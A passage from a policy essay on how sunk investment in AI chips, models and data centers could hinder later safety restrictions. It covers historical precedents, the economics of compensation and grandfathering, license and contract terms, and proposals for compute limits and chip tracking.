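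These explanations are tentative because six cases are too few to separate the effects of four or five causes, especially when several occur together. Famous cases are also a selected sample. People write about the Montreal Protocol because it worked, and about the coal exemption because it went badly wrong. A more serious problem is that a government adopted some restriction in every case. If past investment mostly hinders restrictions by keeping proposals from becoming law, the clearest examples would leave no court rulings or settlements to study, and any list like this one would make restrictions look more durable than they are.

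### How far does the comparison apply to AI?

AI chips age much faster than boilers, which makes an exemption for existing equipment less dangerous. If a law exempted only chips already in use and they lasted five or six years, most of the exempt capacity would be gone within that time. But a badly worded exemption that covered a whole data center and let the owner replace the chips inside could keep the site exempt for decades, much like the coal plants whose owners modernized them under the old rules.

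Exempting models could cause more trouble than exempting chips, because a model's weights don't wear out. A company could run an exempt model on new chips indefinitely, and the model might become cheaper to use each year. Companies would probably replace most exempt models quickly to stay competitive, but if the new rules made better models much slower or more expensive to release, the old ones would stay attractive for longer, for the same reason that old boilers did.

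The successful schedules also look slow compared with the pace of AI. Seven years is longer than the useful life of most AI chips, and developers could release and replace several generations of models in that time. A schedule built around normal replacement would be cheap for AI, perhaps cheaper than for phone networks. It would suit a risk that grows gradually, but it would be little use against a model that was already dangerous.

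The potential cost is also much larger for AI. Congress took four years to fill a gap of about $3 billion in funding for the removal of phone equipment. The AI industry's unrecovered investment is roughly estimated at $1.2 trillion, about 240 times the cost of the whole removal program. No realistic restriction would wipe out all of that value, but a plan that relied on Congress to pay most of the owners' losses would have little chance.

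Restrictions on AI face a problem from foreign rivals that most of these earlier restrictions didn't. Germany made its own reactors safe by closing them, and Britain protects its own networks by removing Huawei equipment, whatever other countries do. If one country stops training dangerous AI models and others continue, the country that stops is only partly protected. CFCs are the closest match, because the damage was global and production could move. The Montreal Protocol combined trade restrictions with money and extra time for poorer countries. Scientists can also measure CFCs in the air, which is how they found the illegal production in China. No similar instrument detects AI training runs, so limits on them would be harder to enforce in that respect.

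The comparison with AI may be weakest on substitutes. A replacement coolant could keep food cold without destroying ozone, because the property that made the old coolant useful was separate from the one that made it harmful. Some AI risks can also be separated from what makes the systems useful. A government that worries about one careless developer can move its work to another, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Claude, and a model that helps people make weapons might be replaced by one that reliably refuses to. But if the danger comes from how capable the most advanced systems are, any substitute that works equally well will be about equally dangerous. Users would have to accept something worse, which the strawberry growers refused to do for more than ten years.

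The wind farm cases are probably the best guide to what would happen first if a US agency tried to stop a half-finished AI project. The developer would tell a judge how much it had spent, how much each day of delay was costing and why it could never recover the money. The agency would be in a weaker position if it had approved the project earlier, because it would have to explain what it had learned since then. No US agency currently approves training runs, so an agency trying to stop one now would not have that problem.

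## Should investors be compensated, and how can new commitments leave room for restrictions?

A government can compensate investors even when no court would order it to, as Congress did for the small phone companies that had to replace Huawei equipment. Whether it should compensate AI companies depends on how the expectation of payment would change what the companies build and what governments ban. Governments can also avoid part of the problem by writing new contracts, subsidies and licenses so that later restrictions don't break any promises.

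### When is compensation worth its cost?

In 1967 the legal scholar Frank Michelman argued that the government should pay compensation when the demoralization costs of not paying would exceed the settlement costs of paying, as Miceli and Segerson explain in *Regulatory Takings* (2011). Settlement costs are the time and money it takes to work out who lost what and to pay them. Demoralization costs include the distress of the losers and their sympathizers, and the investments that other people decide not to make because the government didn't pay.

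An order that made a single developer delete a model would probably meet this test. The government would have only one claim to settle, and other developers would wonder whether they were next. A limit on all large training runs probably wouldn't. Chip owners, landlords, cloud customers and shareholders could all claim losses, many of them hard to value, and no company could say it had been singled out. Cases in between are hard to judge, because nobody can measure demoralization and people who hope for payment have reason to exaggerate it.

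Michelman worried that investors who expected no payment would build too little. Economists later pointed out that investors who expect full payment will build too much. Suppose a data center costs $100 million and will return $130 million unless the government bans the work it does. There is a 40 percent chance that the work will prove dangerous, in which case the government will ban it and the site will be worth nothing. The expected return is:

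0.6 × $130 million = $78 million

An investor who expects no compensation won't build, and that is the right decision, because the project loses $22 million on average. Now suppose the government promises to refund the cost if it imposes a ban:

0.6 × $130 million + 0.4 × $100 million = $118 million

With the refund, the investor expects to gain $18 million and so builds a project that should not be built. Taxpayers expect to pay $40 million, so the expected loss to society is still $22 million.

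Compensation can also make projects too large, as Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro showed in *The Taking of Land* (1984). In the version of their model that Miceli and Segerson present, an owner spends x on a property worth V(x), and the government takes or restricts it with probability p. The best amount for society is the one at which another dollar of spending adds a dollar of expected value:

(1 − p) × V′(x) = 1

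If V(x) is 20√x, in millions of dollars, and p is 0.4, the owner should spend $36 million on a site worth $120 million. An owner who will receive the full market value either way ignores p and spends $100 million on a site worth $200 million. The extra $64 million of spending adds only $48 million of expected value, so $16 million goes to waste.

A fixed payment avoids this problem. If the owner would receive $120 million after a ban regardless of what it had built, any spending above $36 million would again be at its own risk. But the government has to work out a sensible size for the project in advance, which is hard in an industry that changes as quickly as AI.

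*Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings* disputes that this problem exists. In its model, landowners know that their own property taxes will pay for any compensation, so the effects of the compensation and the taxes on investment cancel out. That might be roughly true in a town where most residents own land, but it doesn't describe AI well, because a few companies would receive most of the compensation and taxpayers across the country would pay for it.

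### Legal change as a business risk

The legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow made the broadest argument against compensation. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (Kaplow, 1986), he argued that the risk of a new law is much like any other business risk, and that markets usually handle such risks better than government relief does. He restated the argument more cautiously in *Transition Policy* (Kaplow, 2003), using a comparison with floods. People build less on a flood plain if they must pay for flood damage themselves. If the government pays for half the damage, they build more, and they can buy private insurance for the other half. Likewise, the maker of a product that might prove harmful should produce less of it until the danger is clearer, and the prospect of a ban without compensation leads it to do so.

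Investors can also spread the risk. Someone who owns shares in many industries loses little if an AI law hurts one of them, and large companies with many shareholders are in a similar position. A small developer like RCM Hill, which had staked nearly $1 million on one Texas site, can't do this as easily.

Kaplow adds that governments create gains as well as losses. AI companies have benefited from tariff exemptions and faster tax deductions, and nobody expects them to return the money. If they also received compensation whenever a rule changed against them, they would keep the gains and pass the losses to the government. They would also have more reason to lobby for favors, because a favor is worth more if the government has to pay to withdraw it.

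He also rejects the argument that investors deserve payment because they expected the old law to last. If governments never compensated anyone, investors would have no reason to expect compensation, so their expectations can't determine what the policy should be. This is a fair criticism of vague appeals to reliance, but it is weaker against a specific promise, because someone who signs a contract has paid for the other side's commitment, usually by accepting a lower price.

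The economic argument for protecting companies is better when they complied with earlier safety rules. Shavell (2008) pointed out in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* that such companies have already produced some of the benefit a new rule would bring. Suppose developers had to install a safeguard that prevents $80 million of expected harm, and someone then invents one that costs $30 million and prevents $90 million. A developer with no safeguard should install the new one, but a developer that already has the old one would spend $30 million to prevent another $10 million of harm, so the government should probably exempt it. This argument applies only to companies that spent money on safety, so it doesn't justify protecting a company that only bought more chips.

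### What if the government bans things for bad reasons?

The case against compensation assumes that governments mostly ban things that should be banned. Kaplow acknowledges this assumption and concedes that the answer can change if it is false. If the $100 million data center in the earlier example has only a 10 percent chance of proving dangerous, there may be another 30 percent chance that the government will ban it for a bad reason, such as helping a rival or punishing the owner for its politics. The investor then still faces a 40 percent chance of a ban and still expects $78 million, so he still doesn't build.

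This time society loses a good project. If the government banned only dangerous work, the site would return 0.9 × $130 million, or $117 million, for a cost of $100 million. A promise to refund the cost after an unjustified ban could rescue the project, but only if the prospect of paying makes the government stop imposing such bans:

| Chance of a ban | Compensation | Investor expects | Builds? | Taxpayers expect to pay | Society's gain or loss |
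|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% justified | None | $78 million | No | $0 | $0 |
| 40% justified | Refund of cost | $118 million | Yes | $40 million | −$22 million |
| 10% justified, 30% unjustified | None | $78 million | No | $0 | $0 |
| 10% justified; the refund deters unjustified bans | Refund after unjustified bans | $117 million | Yes | $0 | +$17 million |
| 10% justified, 30% unjustified despite the refund | Refund after unjustified bans | $108 million | Yes | $30 million | −$22 million |

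In the last row, the refund protects the investor but doesn't reduce the waste. This is realistic because the officials who impose a ban rarely pay for it. The Energy Department, for example, has kept breaking its promise to collect nuclear waste while the Treasury pays the damages. But Kaplow notes that charging an agency for the costs of its rules could make officials too reluctant to act, since they don't personally receive the benefits of a good rule either.

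Miceli and Segerson favor a rule like the one in the fourth row, under which the government pays in full if a restriction costs more than it is worth and otherwise pays nothing. In their model, this gives both sides the right incentives. But to apply it to AI, a court would have to judge the chance of a disaster that hadn't happened. The economist William Fischel proposed a simpler standard of paying only when a rule demands more than normal good behavior. Courts could look to developers' published safety policies to decide what is normal, though developers would then have a reason to publish weaker ones.

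In 1994, Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller compared telephone regulation in five countries and gave the best-known account of why investors need protection from governments. A phone network, like a data center, will stay in use once it is built, even at prices that never repay its cost. Companies that foresee a regulator setting such prices won't invest unless something credibly limits its discretion. Britain set that limit through licenses. The telephone regulator could change BT's license only if BT agreed, or if the competition authority investigated and found that the existing terms harmed the public.

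This is also the strongest reason to honor the expectations of investors in data centers. But BT's license could still change. Britain promised that someone other than the regulator would check the reasons first, and an AI safety law could offer the same protection.

Refusing to compensate owners can even cause overbuilding. Miceli and Segerson show that if a government weighs a technology's danger against the value a ban would destroy, an owner who expects too little compensation can protect itself from a ban by building more. The nuclear executive who hoped to build so many plants that nobody could stop them had a similar strategy. Kaplow doubts that this effect matters much, since one owner's extra building rarely changes a decision about a whole industry and the owner loses more if the ban comes anyway. AI may be an exception, because a handful of companies do so much of the spending.

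These arguments support compensation for AI companies mainly when a government seizes property, singles out one company or breaks a specific promise. They give little support for refunding the costs of a safety rule that applies to every developer of powerful models.

### Does uncertainty itself deter investment?

A company that could operate under a strict rule may still hold back from investing if it can't tell what the rule will be. In their April 2026 review, *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen found mixed evidence on whether regulation itself harms innovation, but consistent evidence that uncertainty about it discourages investment, especially by smaller firms. In one study of medical devices in the United States, companies with the first device of a new kind spent about a third longer in the approval process than those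 that followed, and the delays shrank when regulators published objective guidance.

Some of the other evidence is less relevant. One study the review cites linked uncertainty about monetary policy to lower spending on innovation, which is weak evidence about safety rules. Another, covering 61 countries, found that profits fell by an average of 8 percent at companies heavily exposed to the EU's data protection law, but this measures the burden of a rule already in place. The review also finds that uncertainty sometimes only delays a project, which costs less than losing it.

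The AI build-out suggests that the largest companies can tolerate a lot of regulatory uncertainty. They committed more than $3 trillion while Congress, the White House and the states were still fighting over who should regulate AI. They might have spent more under settled rules, and that total wouldn't reflect small companies that stayed out of the market.

A Cato Institute paper on state AI laws emphasizes the products that companies never develop because of regulation. It counts more than 600 state AI bills in 2024, fewer than 100 of which became law, and argues that differences between states create uncertainty for developers. The paper relies more on economic reasoning than on measurements of this effect. It cites forecasts that AI could raise world output by 2 to 10 percent within a few years. A restriction that delayed even the lowest of those gains by a year would cost about $2 trillion.

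Governments can't remove all of this uncertainty, and they shouldn't try. When nobody knows whether a technology is dangerous, a promise not to restrict it would only move the risk from investors to the public. In the first version of the $100 million project, the investor was right to be deterred. But governments can reduce doubts about who will decide, what evidence they will need and how much notice companies will get. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen also criticize President Trump's order against state AI laws, which they think may itself leave companies unsure which laws will survive.

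### Contracts and licenses with room for change

The easiest way for a government to protect itself is to say in writing that the rules may change. Since 1954, the US Atomic Energy Act has made every nuclear license subject to later changes in the law and in the regulator's rules, so an owner can hardly claim that it expected the rules to stay the same. In 1988 the regulator also gave owners some protection. Before imposing a new requirement on an existing plant, it had to show that the change would make the public substantially safer and was worth the cost. It did not have to show this if the plant would not be adequately safe without the change.

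A lease of federal land for a data center could use similar language. It might state that the lease doesn't limit later laws or rules on AI safety, and that the developer is responsible for complying with them. This would make a claim like the one in *Winstar* very hard to win. The developer may ask for lower rent in return for taking on a risk that the government would otherwise share.

Expiry dates also leave room for later restrictions. Under the Clean Water Act, a permit to discharge pollution into a river lasts at most five years, and regulators can change or end it sooner for good cause. Five years is also a common estimate of how long an AI chip stays useful, so a five-year data center permit would let an owner recover most of what it spent on its first chips before renewal. For a model, a five-year approval would be far too long, because developers replace their best models much more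 often. Some governments make much longer commitments, such as Virginia's sales tax exemption, which can run until 2050 for the largest operators.

Termination rights are standard in federal purchases but much less common in loan guarantees, leases and tax agreements. Federal rules also let agencies write a term into grants that allows them to stop paying when an award no longer serves their priorities. The Trump administration used such terms in 2025 to end thousands of grants, and many recipients sued. Levy and Spiller's investors would fear a right that broad. A government that wants to be able to end a commitment for safety reasons could ask for a narrower right, which applies only after a named agency has published a finding of serious danger.

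Some contracts also cap compensation in advance. When a federal agency signs a multiyear purchase, the contract can set a cancellation ceiling, which is the most the vendor can receive if the government cancels the remaining years. The ceiling falls as the contract runs. For the AI vendor described earlier, which spent $6 million on a secure installation under a five-year contract, the ceiling might start at $6 million and fall by $1.2 million a year. The vendor's lenders would know how much they could lose, and officials would know the largest possible bill before deciding on a restriction.

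The size of a cap matters. With a 40 percent chance of a justified ban, the $100 million project breaks even for its investor if the refund is $55 million:

0.6 × $130 million + 0.4 × $55 million = $100 million

Any lower cap would rightly discourage the investor from building, but would still cover part of the loss for someone who had already built.

Agencies can also plan for the loss of a supplier. In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office told them to guard against vendor lock-in when they buy AI, for example with contract terms that let them move their data elsewhere. After the Pentagon's seven months without a settled replacement for Claude, an agency might also test each year whether a second company's model could take over important tasks if it lost its main supplier.

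When a government softens a restriction for existing owners, the method affects how much danger remains. Kaplow ranks compensation above grandfathering, because a company that receives money stops making the harmful product, while an exempt company keeps making it. He ranks a delay for everyone lowest, because it also lets new companies in. He would often prefer to impose most of a restriction at once. If the first steps of a rule prevent the most harm, imposing 90 percent of it immediately gives up much less than a tenth of the benefit.

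Delaying a ban looks better when equipment wears out quickly, as AI chips do. In the earlier example of a $50 billion site, an immediate ban at the end of the second year would strand up to $21 billion of chip value. If the government announced the ban at that point but let the chips run for two more years, the figure would fall to $7 billion. Like the exemptions and phase-outs discussed earlier, such a grace period should apply to individual chips, not the whole site, and it suits only risks that grow slowly.

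### Who should pay for idle power lines?

The Ohio pricing rules mentioned earlier limit what other electricity customers lose if a restriction leaves a data center idle, because the owner must still pay for most of the capacity it reserved. According to Columbia Law School, the rules apply to projects of at least 25 megawatts. Developers must commit for the time the site takes to reach full size plus at least eight years, and those with weak credit must provide financial security.

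Suppose a site has reserved grid capacity that costs $120 million a year, and it must pay at least 85 percent of that amount. If a safety restriction closes the site with six years left on the contract, the owner still owes $612 million unless it negotiates a smaller exit fee. Under ordinary pricing, households and other businesses could have to pay much of that bill.

Rules like Ohio's therefore remove one political argument against restrictions, that closing a data center will raise everyone's electricity bill. But they also give the owner another fixed cost during a shutdown, and so another reason to oppose one. It still seems right to put the cost on the owner, who can consider the risk before building, since households have no say.

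Some local governments use bonds in the same way. Susquehanna County in Pennsylvania requires owners to dismantle a data center within 12 months of the end of its useful life and to set aside money for the work. Oil and gas companies have long had to set aside money for cleanup before they drill. A bond protects the public even if the owner goes bankrupt, when a promise to pay would be worth little.

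### Radical Optionality

Two programs published in 2026 look beyond individual contracts and address how governments can keep the ability to restrict AI. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to avoid strict rules for now and spend heavily on the ability to regulate later. Their premise is that AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within ten years. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, and a competent regulator takes years to build. They conclude that preparation is worth almost any amount of public money, even if a particular measure has a 95 percent chance of proving useless.

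Most of their measures would cost AI companies little. They want developers to publish basic safety information and report sensitive details privately to the federal government. A rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required such reports, and they estimate that about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months. They also want better pay for government AI experts and legal protection for employees who report serious dangers, even when no one has broken a law. The government could also require companies that want federal contracts to meet security standards that make their models harder to steal, as it already does with defense contractors for other sensitive information.

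For stricter rules, they suggest if-then commitments, which take effect only when a specified event occurs. A legislature could decide now, for example, that developers must get approval for new models once testers find that a model can substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon. Developers would know the rule before they invested. It is hard to choose a trigger that will still make sense later. A bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on top of another whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions under elected officials' supervision.

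They leave out broader emergency powers because they take seriously the danger that governments will abuse new powers. Their other argument for waiting is that early rules, too, are hard to undo. Discussions of lock-in that consider only investment miss this. A badly designed licensing system would gain its own staff, consultants and protected companies, all with an interest in keeping it.

The program's main weakness is that it does little to slow the growth of obstacles to later restrictions. Skilled officials with excellent information could still face a trillion dollars of new investment and public agencies that can't work without AI. The essay also overstates how clearly waiting is the realistic choice. It said a moratorium on data center construction had "no realistic chance of becoming law in the near future," but New York has since paused permits for the largest data centers there.

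### The Closing Window

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) is more worried about losing the physical ability to restrict AI. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international halt to the development of more advanced AI. The paper examines what governments would need if they later decided on a halt, and which changes would make one impossible, but it doesn't call for an immediate halt.

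His plan would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power but let people keep using existing models that weren't catastrophically dangerous. Customers would keep their services and data centers would keep some income, so the plan would disturb far fewer commitments than a general shutdown. It would also be easier to enforce, because training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch much smaller groups of chips, and no one knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

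Better methods will also reduce the number of chips that training requires. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years at the slow rate, and fewer than 30 at the fast rate. A limit based on computing power might work for years at the slow rate but hardly at all at the fast rate.

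For this reason he wants governments to act on hardware now. They would look for existing stockpiles of AI chips, require new chips to report their location and encourage small buyers to rent computing power from large data centers. They would also keep chip manufacturing in a few countries and fund ways to check what chips are doing. He considers some obstacles reversible, including the political influence of AI companies. He thinks it would be difficult to reverse dependence on AI and almost impossible to reverse the release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

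The plan has drawbacks. Steering small buyers toward large cloud companies would give those companies more customers and more influence over policy, and Barnett lists such influence as an obstacle to restraint. A chip that stops working unless it reports its location might fail at a bad time, or give a hostile government a way to disable it. And because nobody can tell where the point of no return lies, people can justify almost any measure at almost any date by saying it must come before that point. Barnett replies that his proposals impose little burden compared with the risk, which is more convincing for locating chips than for limiting who may buy them.

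The two programs overlap a good deal. Both would have developers report what their models can do, and both would protect employees who warn the government. Winter and Bullock oppose a treaty to ban advanced AI development, but a government could adopt their program and track chips as well.

Tracking depends more on timing, because a chip sold without a location device may stay in use for years. Suppose every new chip had one from next year, chips lasted five years and spending kept growing at the 49 percent a year assumed earlier. After two years, tracked chips would make up about 64 percent of those in use, measured by price, so fast growth would help make up for a late start. But Barnett is concerned about the absolute number of chips that governments can't find, and the remaining 36 percent could still be enough for many large training runs.
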